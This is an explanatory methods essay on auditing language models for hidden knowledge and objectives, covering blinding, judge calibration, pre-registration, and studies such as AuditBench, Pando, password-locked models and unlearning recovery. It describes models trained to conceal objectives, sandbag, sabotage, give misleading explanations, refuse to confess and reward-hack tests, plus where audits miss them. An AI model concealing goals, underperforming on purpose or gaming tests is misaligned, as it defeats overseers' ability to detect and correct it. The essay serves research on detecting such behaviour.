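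A long text that a model repeats exactly may not be what it appears to be, because the model could have memorised a public document, a piece of fiction about AI, or someone's guess at a system prompt. Weiss's ten matching outputs were good evidence that the model had stored the text, but they couldn't establish that Anthropic had written it or trained the model to follow it. Askell's confirmation was needed for that, and it rested on Anthropic's knowledge of its own training rather than on the model's outputs.

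Even when a developer confirms that an extraction is based on a real document, some of its sentences may be invented. An auditor should therefore compare the extracted text with the official text passage by passage and count the additions as well as the matches. Developers may also ignore false extractions, or decline to comment on true ones that embarrass them, so we can't use the confirmed cases to estimate how often a stable, detailed and plausible extraction is wrong.

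## Blinding the auditor and the judge, and fixing the analysis in advance

An auditor who knows that a model's secret word is "gold" will tend to ask about metals. A judge who knows that a reply came from a promising new method may accept "something valuable" as close enough. A researcher who rewords a forced opening until it works on the test questions has fitted it to those questions. Each of them can make a useless method look effective without meaning to, even in an experiment with the right control arms.

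Auditors shouldn't know the secret, or they may put the answer into their questions or read it into a vague reply. Judges shouldn't know which arm of the experiment a transcript came from, or their expectations may affect the scoring. Whoever tunes the method shouldn't see the test questions, or the final score may not carry over to new questions.

The judge, unlike the auditor, needs to know the secret. NIST, the US standards agency, found that its automated transcript reviewer spotted shortcuts more reliably when it had information about each task's intended solution. The same person, or the same conversation with a model, therefore can't serve as both auditor and judge.

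### Keeping the secret from the auditor

The sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues shows how much work blinding takes. The blue team was forbidden to try to identify the public model each target came from, because it could then have compared the two models' scores. Team members who thought they had learned this, or anything about how the red team had trained the models, had to say so. A referee enforced the rules, and the practice game was partly a check for leaks. The blue team didn't learn its first-phase results until the end, because the same five models appeared in both phases of the final game.

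Even a blinded auditor usually has some information about the model. The auditors in the secret-word study knew what kind of secret to look for, and in many games the auditor knows that the model is hiding something, so "nothing to report" is never the right answer. It can be the right answer if the test includes benign models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. One person working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly. Coin flips would do that one time in 32, and random guesses by an auditor who knew there were three saboteurs would do it one time in ten. The saboteurs weren't trained to conceal themselves, though, which made the test easier than most audits.

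### The hidden-objective game

In the best-known blind audit, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, March 2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores answers during training, then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model with auditing tools. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours for testing such tools. The audit included no models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure how often teams would wrongly report one.

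Three successes out of four are good evidence that people can find a concealed objective without knowing it in advance, but poor evidence that any particular tool helped. Teams differ in skill, access, working habits and luck, and the game yields only one result per team. Suppose the team that failed had also been the only one without a certain tool. Even if the tool made no difference, and exactly one team was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without the tool.

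Rerunning the game with the tools swapped between teams would help, but a team that has learned the answer can't play again, and recruiting new teams is expensive. An experimenter would need about 58 teams with the tool and 58 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a tool that raises the success rate from 50% to 75%.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaces the human teams with AI agents, which can start from the same state as often as needed. The agents could chat with the target, search its training data and read its internal states. One agent hypothesized from internal readings that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it with further tests. A single agent solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, though some of the increase comes from the larger budget.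 Four independent runs at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time.

Anthropic reports that reading internal states and searching the training data were key to winning. This supports crediting those tools when agents use them, but may not apply to people, because the agents sometimes lost track during long investigations in ways that a person wouldn't. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, and acknowledges that this may make the results unrepresentative.

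### Signs that reveal the arm

Removing the label from a transcript doesn't hide which arm it came from if the text shows what the experimenter did. A forced opening is the clearest case. In *AuditBench*, the prefilling tool returns the opening joined to the model's continuation, so a judge who reads both can recognise the method and may also credit the model with words the auditor wrote. Cutting the opening solves this but may leave only a word such as "gold", which means little by itself. The experimenter can restore context by placing the same neutral description, such as "reply to a question about the secret word", above the transcripts in both arms.

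Garbled text is harder to mask. When Cywiński and colleagues added noise to a model's internal states, the clue was sometimes a stray emoji, so a clean-up step that deleted odd symbols would have deleted the disclosure too. Length can also reveal which arm a reply came from. Steered replies in *AuditBench* stop at 100 tokens, so a judge would soon learn to recognize them unless the control replies had the same limit.

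Often the simplest solution is to keep the transcripts from the judge. The auditor reads the raw material and commits to a guess, and the judge sees only the guess and the correct answer. The main score in *AuditBench* works roughly like this, with a judge comparing the agent's predictions with the planted behaviour. For a separate measure of whether a tool's output contains useful evidence, the judge also receives a description of the technique. It probably needs one, since a list of words from a model's middle layers makes little sense without an explanation. But the description may lead the judge to expect more from some tools than from others, so the main score is better protected against bias.

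The target model can also reveal the arm, for example when a judge compares it with a no-secret model. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts and found 2,240 in which the target finished its reply and then invented the user's next message. All but five of these came from models trained with one method. A bug in that method's training data caused the problem, and the researchers corrected it, retrained the models and reran the experiments. Before the fix, anyone who noticed the pattern could have recognised those models without learning anything about their secrets.

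To check whether masking works, the experimenter can ask judges to guess which arm each transcript came from. The judges should guess only for transcripts without a disclosure, because if the method works, a disclosure will suggest the arm. The experimenter can also have someone score a sample before and after masking, to see whether masking removed any disclosures.

### Calibrating the judge

Automated grading, often by another language model, offers scale and consistency, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. But a consistent judge can make the same mistake every time. Let p be the true disclosure rate, s the share of real disclosures that the judge accepts, and f the share of non-disclosures that it wrongly accepts. Then

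measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose that s is 90%, f is 10%, and a method truly raises disclosure from 20% to 50%. The judge will report a rise from 26% to 50%, which understates the 30-point effect as 24 points. If s and f are the same in both arms, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (s − f).

Errors that differ between the arms are worse, because they can make a useless method appear to work. If the true disclosure rate is 20% in both arms, and the judge accepts 90% of true disclosures in each but wrongly accepts 20% of non-disclosures from the method and 10% from the control, the measured rates will be 34% and 26%, a false gain of eight points.

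People who don't know which arm each transcript came from should therefore label a sample from each arm, and the experimenter should compare their labels with the judge's separately for each arm. The sample has to be fairly large. If the judge wrongly accepts eight of 80 non-disclosures, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 19%. That range is too wide to rule out a gap between arms like the one that produced the false effect above, where the error rates were 10% and 20%.

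The quality of human labels depends on the instructions given to the labelers. In *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI*, the AI Security Institute expects automated graders to agree more with human experts as models improve, but thinks they will still need a clear description of a correct answer. It typically revises questions and marking guidance together over two or three rounds. For a disclosure experiment, these revisions should use practice transcripts and finish before the test begins. Otherwise, the researchers may adjust the definition of success to suit the method.

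### Vague guesses and long lists

"The model tries to please the user" could loosely describe several of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench*, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and encouraging emotional attachment. A judge that accepts this description for all of them rewards vague answers. *AuditBench* instructs its judge of tool outputs to reject terms that fit many behaviours, but the judge accepts output that points to the right area if further investigation would probably uncover the behaviour. That standard is reasonable for identifying a useful lead, but it would be too generous for deciding whether the model disclosed the behaviour.

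An experimenter can measure how lenient a judge is by giving it the wrong answer key. For example, if the judge compares guesses about the flattery model with the behaviour of a model that invents citations, it should accept almost none of them.

A lenient judge inflates the success rate more when the auditor gets many guesses. The *AuditBench* agent makes ten predictions after each investigation and succeeds if any of them is right. Suppose a judge marked each prediction separately and wrongly accepted 2% of bad ones. Ten bad predictions would then earn a success about 18% of the time. Even a perfect judge would sometimes find a match, because ten common suspicions about AI models may well include the right one.

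Every tool in *AuditBench* gets the same number of predictions, which makes comparisons between tools fairer, but the success rates don't show how often an agent could have named the behaviour with one guess. To see how much the extra guesses raise the success rate, an experimenter can have auditors rank their guesses, then report success for the first guess as well as for all ten. Asking an auditor for ten guesses before it has any contact with the target would show how often it can name the behaviour from general suspicion alone.

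### Keeping the test questions from whoever tunes the method

Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools. For the sparse autoencoder tool, they tried 11 cut-offs for filtering out incoherent readings and kept the one that gave the most evidence about these 12 models' behaviours. They then included the same models in the main results.

One of the models in the development set, which is sceptical of AI regulation, also appears as a success story. The agent identified its behaviour in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder tool. The researchers tuned the tool on quick tests rather than full investigations, so the gain is probably not all overfitting, but its size is hard to trust. The other success story is better evidence because it involves a behaviour that was not in the development set, giving Anthropic researchers only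 positive feedback. The ordinary agent usually missed this behaviour. With a tool that has the target write many user messages, the agent caught it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Holding back questions is enough if the claim is about new questions to the same model. A claim about new secrets also requires holding back secrets, since a method tuned on the secret word "gold" may work partly because of something peculiar to that word.

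### Registering the plan

Blinding doesn't stop researchers from choosing the analysis after they have seen the results. For example, they might decide to count a translation of the secret word as a success after noticing that the method produces translations. If a team tries ten useless methods, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If the team then reports only that method, readers won't know that it tried others.

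Medicine and psychology deal with this through pre-registration, in which researchers submit their plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting data. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell et al., 2026) adapts the practice to AI evaluations. Its protocol has six phases. The first three cover the goals, the design and the project plan, and end with registration. Data collection then begins with a pilot, a small trial run that may reveal problems. Researchers can still change the plan but must document any changes. After the analysis, they file a final report alongside the original plan and explain every deviation.

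For a test of a forced opening, the registered plan might look like this:

| Decision | Example of a registered choice |
|---|---|
| Arms | Forced opening, neutral opening of equal length, no opening |
| Success | The auditor's first guess is the secret word or a direct translation |
| Runs | 200 per arm, on questions that nobody used for tuning |
| Exclusions | Only runs in which the server returned no reply |
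| Judge | Model version, marking guidance and answer key |
| Main comparison | Success with the forced opening minus success with the neutral one |

A public plan that names the secret would unblind the auditor, so the answer key should stay private until the end. *PREP-Eval* allows private registration. But public registration discourages researchers from registering a study they have already run, because outsiders may suggest changes to the plan that are awkward to make once the data exist.

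The AI Security Institute's protocol lists steps for its own researchers: choose an appropriate baseline, identify a specific type of analysis, run a pilot study and avoid data leakage, which here would include test questions reaching whoever tunes the method. Researchers also report negative results, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed work. The protocol covers tests of a model's abilities, but its requirements apply equally well to tests for hidden knowledge. The reports are internal, so they are less useful to outside readers, who still need to know how many methods failed before one succeeded.

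### Exploration and confirmation

Many people who do this work would object that elicitation is a craft. Nobody can write down the best way to question an unfamiliar model before talking to it, so a fixed plan may lock in a bad prompt. The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. METR (2024), a research group that tests AI models, described its own elicitation guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The *AuditBench* tools also needed a lot of adjustment. Raw internal readings were too long and noisy for the agents to use, so the researchers developed several stages of filtering.

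The objection correctly describes how people find good methods, but researchers can test a method on separate questions. With 100 questions, a researcher might explore freely on 30, changing the prompt after every reply, then freeze the method, register the plan and run both arms on the other 70. The protocol from Carro and colleagues allows exploratory analysis as long as the report identifies it. Splitting the questions makes the test smaller, and a method frozen too early may score lower than it could have. More exploration can fix the low score, provided the researcher has another set of unseen questions for the next test.

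The split is hardest to arrange in a real audit, where there may be only one model and one suspected secret, with no second secret to hold back. After finding a candidate secret, the auditor can still freeze the procedure and compare fresh samples from the target and a no-secret model. But the auditor chose the procedure because it worked on this secret, so its success rate here poorly predicts how it would do on another.

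## Comparing internal-access tools with plain questioning on equal terms

Reading a model's internal states takes access to its weights, special software and a lot of work. It is worth doing only if it reveals something that questioning would not. The internal-access tools that Cywiński and colleagues tested often did better than a single question and reply, but asking ten more questions might have worked just as well.

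If an auditor talks to a model, uses a tool to read its internal states and then names its secret, the tool may get credit for something the conversation alone would have revealed. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. A confounder is a second possible cause that an experiment fails to separate from the one it is testing, which in this case is ordinary questioning.

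*Pando* gives every method the same ten questions and answers, so no method can gain by asking more. It also controls how much the models' explanations reveal, by training some models to explain their decisions faithfully, some to give no explanation and some to give a false one.

### Models with planted decision rules

Each model is a copy of Gemma 2 2B, a very small open model, fine-tuned to make one of three yes-or-no decisions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a situation involves a policy violation. Every case has ten attributes, five that are numbers and five that take one of two values. A car's attributes include its price, year, colour and whether it is new or used. The planted rule depends on one to four of the ten. A rule with two attributes might be to buy a used car if it costs less than $20,000 and a new one if it costs less than $60,000.

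The researchers drew a random rule for each model, trained the model on 100,000 examples, and kept it only if it got more than 95% of new cases right. They made 20 models for each combination of three settings, four rule sizes and three kinds of explanation, 720 in total.

The no-explanation models were trained only on cases and decisions. The faithful models were also given a short reason for each decision, taken from the true rule. The misleading models were trained on decisions that followed the true rule, but with reasons from another rule that shared no attributes with it. For example, a model that buys only used cars might explain that it said yes because the car was black. The faithful models hide nothing, so they show how well questioning can work when the explanations are true.

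To test a method, the researchers give an agent ten random cases with the model's decisions. GPT-5.1 works out a rule from them, and GPT-4.1 uses the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 further cases. The score is the share of those predictions that are correct, so guessing would score about 50%. The baseline agent sees only the ten cases and decisions. The questioning agent also sees a prefilled reply for each case, which starts with the model's decision and the word "because" and continues with up to ten tokens written by the model. Every other agent gets the output of an internal-access tool on the same ten cases instead of the prefilled replies.

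### The most that a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can add to what the questions and explanations already provide:

increase in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

The accuracy here is that of an ideal predictor, which makes the best possible use of everything it has. The terms behind I are:

- **D:** the ten cases with the model's decisions
- **V:** any explanation that the auditor got from the model
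- **W:** the tool's output
- **X:** a new case
- **Y:** the model's decision on the new case

I is the conditional mutual information between Y and W given D, V and X. It measures, in nats, how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows D, V and X. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives about 0.69 nats of information.

If I is 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. Suppose the other evidence leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, and the tool's output then makes one of them 60% likely. An ideal predictor's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The output carries almost exactly 0.02 nats, so this gain is about as large as the limit allows.

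A tool can also supply information without improving accuracy. If the other evidence makes "yes" 90% likely and the tool's output moves that to 85% or 95%, the best prediction is still "yes".

The proof uses the fact that an ideal predictor always picks the likelier answer. The tool's output can therefore raise the predictor's accuracy by at most the average amount it changes the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that average change to √(I/2).

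If the tool's output only repeats what the model has already explained, I is zero and an ideal predictor gains nothing from it. A real auditor may have overlooked something that the tool repeats, so their improvement can exceed the limit. Zhong and colleagues use the result to justify giving every method the same cases, but they do not calculate the limit for each tool.

### What the tools added

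Two of the tools measure what the decision depends on. The gradient tool calculates how much a tiny change to the numbers representing each word would shift the balance between "yes" and "no", then adds up the results for each attribute. Relevance patching modifies this calculation. Circuit tracing maps the chains of internal features that lead from the input to the answer. The other tools are the same kinds used in the secret-word study.

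The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three settings and four rule sizes.

| Information given to the agent | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| + prefill | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| + relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| + gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| + logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| + tokens most similar to internal states | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
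| + autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| + circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Questioning with a prefill beat every internal-access tool when the explanations were faithful, but when they were misleading, it did slightly worse than giving the agent only the ten cases. The agent also named attributes from the false rule more often than expected by chance, so some of the false reasons had evidently misled it.

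Relevance patching beat the baseline by about four to six points in all three groups. The extra text its agent received probably doesn't explain the lead, because the logit lens, autoencoder and circuit-tracing agents also received long lists of internal readings and did no better than the baseline. Each score has a 90% confidence interval of about plus or minus two points, so the 3.7-point lead in the misleading group is less certain than the 6.4-point lead in the faithful group.

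It is harder to tell how much of the lead came from new information. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that don't fit the ten cases, and predicts by a vote among the rest. The program has no access to the model's internals, yet it scored 78.5% in the misleading group, almost the same as relevance patching. It had an advantage because it considered only decision trees, while the instructions to GPT-5.1 did not mention that the rule was one. Still, its score means that the ten cases contained more information than the baseline agent got from them. Relevance patching may have worked partly by helping GPT-5.1 make better use of those cases.

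The tool did add something, because it identified the right attributes better than the program did. The measure was an F1 score, which is high only if the agent names most of the attributes in the rule and few others. In the no-explanation group, relevance patching scored 78%, the program 68% and the baseline agent 62%. The 17-point lead over the baseline shrank to five points in prediction accuracy because an agent that knows price matters must still work out the price at which the decision changes.

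The advantage also depends on the number of cases. With three cases, relevance patching led the baseline by about ten points in the no-explanation and misleading groups, but the lead narrowed as the researchers supplied more, up to 50.

None of the agents in the table had both the model's explanation and a tool's output, the combination that the limit describes, so we can't tell whether relevance patching would add anything to a faithful explanation. The agents also couldn't choose their cases. An auditor who could change one attribute at a time would probably learn more from ten questions than from ten random cases, so *Pando* may understate what plain questioning can do.

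### Why most of the readings did not help

To find out what the tools were detecting, Zhong and colleagues converted each tool's output on 80 of the car models into scores for the five two-valued attributes. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on which attribute was being scored, what value it had, and whether it was part of the model's rule. Each column in the table adds to the variation explained by the columns before it.

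| Tool | Which attribute | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features, favouring unusual ones | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Only the last column helps an auditor find the rule. The logit lens mostly reflected which attributes the model associates with buying cars. For example, it scored "price" well above "brand" whether or not either affected the decision. The autoencoder features ranked by gradient didn't have this bias, but they also contained almost no information about the rule.

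In one example, the model answered yes for used cars and no for new ones, and the test case was a used BMW. The autoencoder lists included features for the BMW brand and for car models because the text mentioned a BMW. An agent reading the lists can't tell whether an attribute affects the answer or is merely present. Relevance patching correctly ranked the car's condition first, with a score of 7.9, but price, which wasn't part of the rule, was close behind at 6.8, so even the best tool needs several cases to give a clear answer.

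Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent spend about 25 hours looking for a better method. It tried 78 versions, and the best one beat relevance patching by only one or two points. Some of its improvements were better instructions, such as telling GPT-5.1 to check its rule against every example. Those instructions might have helped the baseline agent just as much.

Damage to the models may explain some of the results. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested 80 of the no-explanation car models and found that training had made them worse at general conversation. In the paper's example, the published model wrote nothing when asked for a reason. A prefill can't elicit much from a model in that state, so the 76.4% in the no-explanation column may understate what questioning would reveal in an undamaged model with the same rule.

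Wang and colleagues then trained new models on the same rules with a gentler method, which restored most of the lost ability. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens might have done better if the original models had lost less of their general ability.

### An agent that runs its own investigation

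In *AuditBench*, the agent chooses its own questions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. They include one that secretly favours Russia's interests and one that grows more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The last stage of training taught the models not to confess. The researchers report in their project summary that, without this stage, models trained on documents about their own behaviour confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts.

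The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always hold long conversations with the target and set system prompts, and in most configurations it has one extra tool. It makes its ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens. The researchers ran each of the 13 configurations 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Three of the extra tools are black-box methods that change the format: prefilling, having the target write the user's messages, and having it continue plain text without chat formatting. Adding any one of them left the success rate at 34.5 to 35.0%.

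The researchers then built a version of each tool in which a second copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the prompts. The agent can give a hint about what to look for and ask for a batch of 20 or 100 prompts. The tool runs them all and returns them with the target's replies. Success rose to 51.6% with prefills, 53.2% with user messages and 58.0% with plain text.

### The technique or the number of prompts

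The results fit into a two-by-two design with one cell missing.

| | Agent writes each prompt | Second model writes batches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | No result |
| Prefills, user messages or plain text | 34.5–35.0% | 51.6–58.0% |

In the missing experiment, the second model would write a batch of 20 or 100 varied questions and ask the target in ordinary chat. If that raised success to 50%, most of the gain would come from using batches, and the best technique would add only eight points. If success stayed at about 36%, batches would help only when combined with one of the special formats.

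The 25,000-token limit covers only what the agent writes, so it doesn't make the comparison equal. If the agent needs 100 tokens to write each question and think about the reply, asking 100 questions would use 10,000 tokens, or two-fifths of the limit. With the batch tools, it can get 100 replies of up to 128 tokens each by writing one short request. Zhong and colleagues criticise *AuditBench* for not limiting the number of questions, since an agent can often get the answer just by asking.

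The agent-written row is also weak evidence that the techniques themselves are useless. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it. Comparing all the runs that offered it with ordinary chat therefore measures the effect of having the tool available rather than using it. Medical statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison, because it counts every patient in the treatment group, including those who never took the drug. If the tool raised success by 15 points in the third of runs that used it and made no difference in the rest, the average gain would be five points.

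A large number of conversations is not enough by itself. Another tool gave the agent summaries of 50 conversations selected from about 318 that Petri, an automated auditor, had held with the target. The agent succeeded 30.9% of the time, slightly less often than with no extra tool. Most of Petri's standard scenarios give the target a chance to sabotage something, which has little to do with behaviours such as flattery. The agent could guide the batch tools with hints, so the relevance of their prompts probably mattered as well as the number.

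There is also some evidence that the format matters. All three batch tools used the same second model and batch sizes, yet plain text beat prefills by more than six points. Its advantage came mostly from models trained on documents, as one would expect if continuing a document brings back something learned from documents.

To separate the effect of collecting many replies from the effect of asking varied questions, an experimenter could compare 100 ordinary chat replies to the same question with single replies to 100 different questions. Repeating both with plain-text continuation would show how much that technique adds in each case. Every agent should have to use its tool at least once, so that a tool's score doesn't include runs in which the agent never used it.

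The comparison between black-box and white-box tools was also unequal. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that even at their best, white-box tools did worse than the batch tools. But the autoencoder, logit lens and activation-oracle tools all gave the agent readings from the same fixed set of 50 general prompts, while the batch tools could produce 100 new prompts at a time on any subject the agent suggested. A fair test would take internal readings from those 100 prompts too. The published results show which tools worked best as built, but they don't show whether a model's internal states or its replies contain more useful evidence.

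### Making the auditor pay for its tools

One way to compare the tools with plain questioning on more equal terms is to give the auditor a fixed number of turns and count each tool request as more than one. Wang and colleagues did this with versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to show one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. The auditor started with ten examples of biased answers. It then had 15 turns, and each request to an internal-access tool used two, so an auditor that made five requests would have five turns left for questions.

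The researchers audited 163 models three times each, and a judge scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. All three internal-access tools helped with the racial bias. With the age bias, steering the model towards honesty lowered the average score by 0.21. The comparison still slightly favoured the tools, because the auditor received internal readings for the ten opening examples from the start.

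These results also show that the elicitation confounder is likely to be large when a model's written reasoning already reveals its bias, which leaves an internal-access tool little to add. Some models mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in their reasoning, although the researchers had trained them only on the final answers. The more often a model did this, the better the auditor did with questions alone (correlation 0.79).

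The auditors being compared should also start with the same information. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gives automated auditors the same 60 turns but different resources, such as the code that the target works on, and reports that elicitation can be sensitive to this context. If the instructions for an internal-access tool describe the kind of secret it usually finds, the auditor without the tool should receive that description too.

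### Good evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues had a judge rate the tools' outputs directly and found that some tools gave strong evidence of the planted behaviour but didn't help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

This is partly because the agent used its tools badly. It often prefilled words that the target would probably have written anyway, which can't reveal much. The batch tools helped by writing varied prompts for the agent.

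Tools also distracted the agent from things it did well. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with no extra tool. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as a drive for self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. The summaries did help the agent find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But for a model that withholds information to protect animals, success fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37.

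Honesty steering hurt performance the most, with a success rate of 22.3%. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. A test that counted confessions without comparing them to those of a model with no secret would have made this tool look effective.

The agent sometimes failed to work out what good evidence meant. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only produces the answers the tests expect. The autoencoder tool listed a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which points towards this behaviour, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model becoming more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

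A judge who knows the answer only has to recognise the evidence, while the agent has to think of the right explanation among thousands.

*Pando* avoids one source of the gap by putting the tool's output directly into the agent's instructions, so the agent can't forget to ask for it. An experimenter using *AuditBench* could do the same, and could also run a version in which the agent chooses from a list of the 14 behaviours. If a tool helps only when the agent has the list, the tool's output contains useful evidence, but the agent can't think of the right behaviour without the list. The agent without the tool needs the same list, because an agent choosing at random from 14 options would succeed 71% of the time with ten different guesses and 7% of the time with one.

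## Telling revealing apart from teaching when the method trains the model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas questioning the model or reading its internal states does not. This makes fine-tuning one of the strongest elicitation methods, but also the one for which it is hardest to show that the model already had the knowledge. If an auditor trains a model on a thousand examples and it then states a fact it did not state before, the fact may already have been in the model or may have come from the examples.

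Teaching a short secret takes very little training. Training on a few examples that say the secret word is "gold" would make almost any model say "gold". Rewards can teach a secret too. If an auditor rewards correct guesses of the user's gender, even a model that never had the secret will soon guess right every time.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how well fine-tuning brings out abilities that a model has but doesn't show. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For example, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to write code as badly as Pythia 1B, a model about a seventh of its size, unless the prompt included the password. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password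 and measured how much of the ability returned.

The four main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining bugs and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less information and is easier to memorise.

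The experiment also includes a rough control for teaching. Pythia 1B wrote the bad code after the researchers had trained it to imitate the strong model on a tenth of the problems, which is nearly 400 for programming. Hundreds of good examples failed to teach this small model an ability that a single example largely restored in the locked model. A closer comparison would be a model of the locked model's size that had never learned to program.

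Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their subject. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below their own performance with the password. An auditor with only mediocre demonstrations may therefore underestimate a model's hidden abilities.

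Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the ability to write code and explain bugs. It worked much less well for maths when the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B, because Pythia solves so few problems that there were hardly any correct answers to reinforce.

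These locks may be easier to open than ones that arise naturally. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as ones locked by later fine-tuning. The researchers had also trained most of the models specifically to do the tasks well with the password, which probably made the hidden ability easier to elicit than it would be in an ordinary model.

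### Keeping the answer out of the training data

The simplest way to rule out teaching is to train the model on data that can't contain the answer. Searching the data for the secret is not enough, because the models in the guessing game described earlier learned their secret words from hints in conversations that never included the words. An auditor who wants a model to reveal the word "gold" must also exclude translations, descriptions and clues.

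Rewards can also teach the model answers. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the scoring program graded 32,000 answers, and each score gave the training process some information about which answers were right. This does no harm if the final test uses different problems. But if the aim is to reveal one secret, rewarding the model for stating it puts the answer into the training. The auditor should instead reward honesty about other things.

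Unlearning is training that tries to remove information from a model, such as knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that further training on completely unrelated data could restore performance almost fully. That data didn't contain the missing knowledge, so the two unlearning methods they tested must have left most of it in the weights.

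A negative result is harder to interpret. If a model still doesn't reveal the secret after training on unrelated data, the model may not contain it, or the training may have been too weak to bring it out. Training on data more closely related to the secret is a stronger test but is more likely to teach the model the secret.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Splitting the facts into a training set and a test set lets an auditor train on closely related data without teaching the model the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used sets of facts that reveal almost nothing about one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. They applied unlearning to all the facts in a set, retrained the model on some of them and tested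 it on the rest. If the model recovers facts it didn't see in retraining, unlearning hid them without removing them.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. Each set had five parts of 157 questions, four for retraining and one for testing. The unlearning data stated the facts in ordinary sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. One unlearning method pushed the model away from the correct statements, another disrupted its internal states when the subject came up, and a third trained it on wrong answers.

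Practice with multiple-choice questions might raise the score by itself, so Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same retraining and compared the two:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method.

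This ratio does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%. Since guessing would give 25%, the unlearned model has recovered about 45 of the 55 points that depend on knowledge, or 83%. That is still most of the knowledge, but the correction matters more when the recovery rate is low.

Recovering the untrained facts is good evidence that they were in the weights, but failing to recover them doesn't prove that they were gone. If a model hid each fact in a different way, learning to state some might not release the others. Deeb and Roger tested a version of this problem with made-up birthdays. They stored the birthdays using only the first half of the model's layers, then trained only the second half to hide some birthdays while still stating others. The hidden birthdays had to still be in the model,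 because the second stage didn't change the layers that stored them. Accuracy on those birthdays was 35% after the hiding and returned to 83% after retraining.

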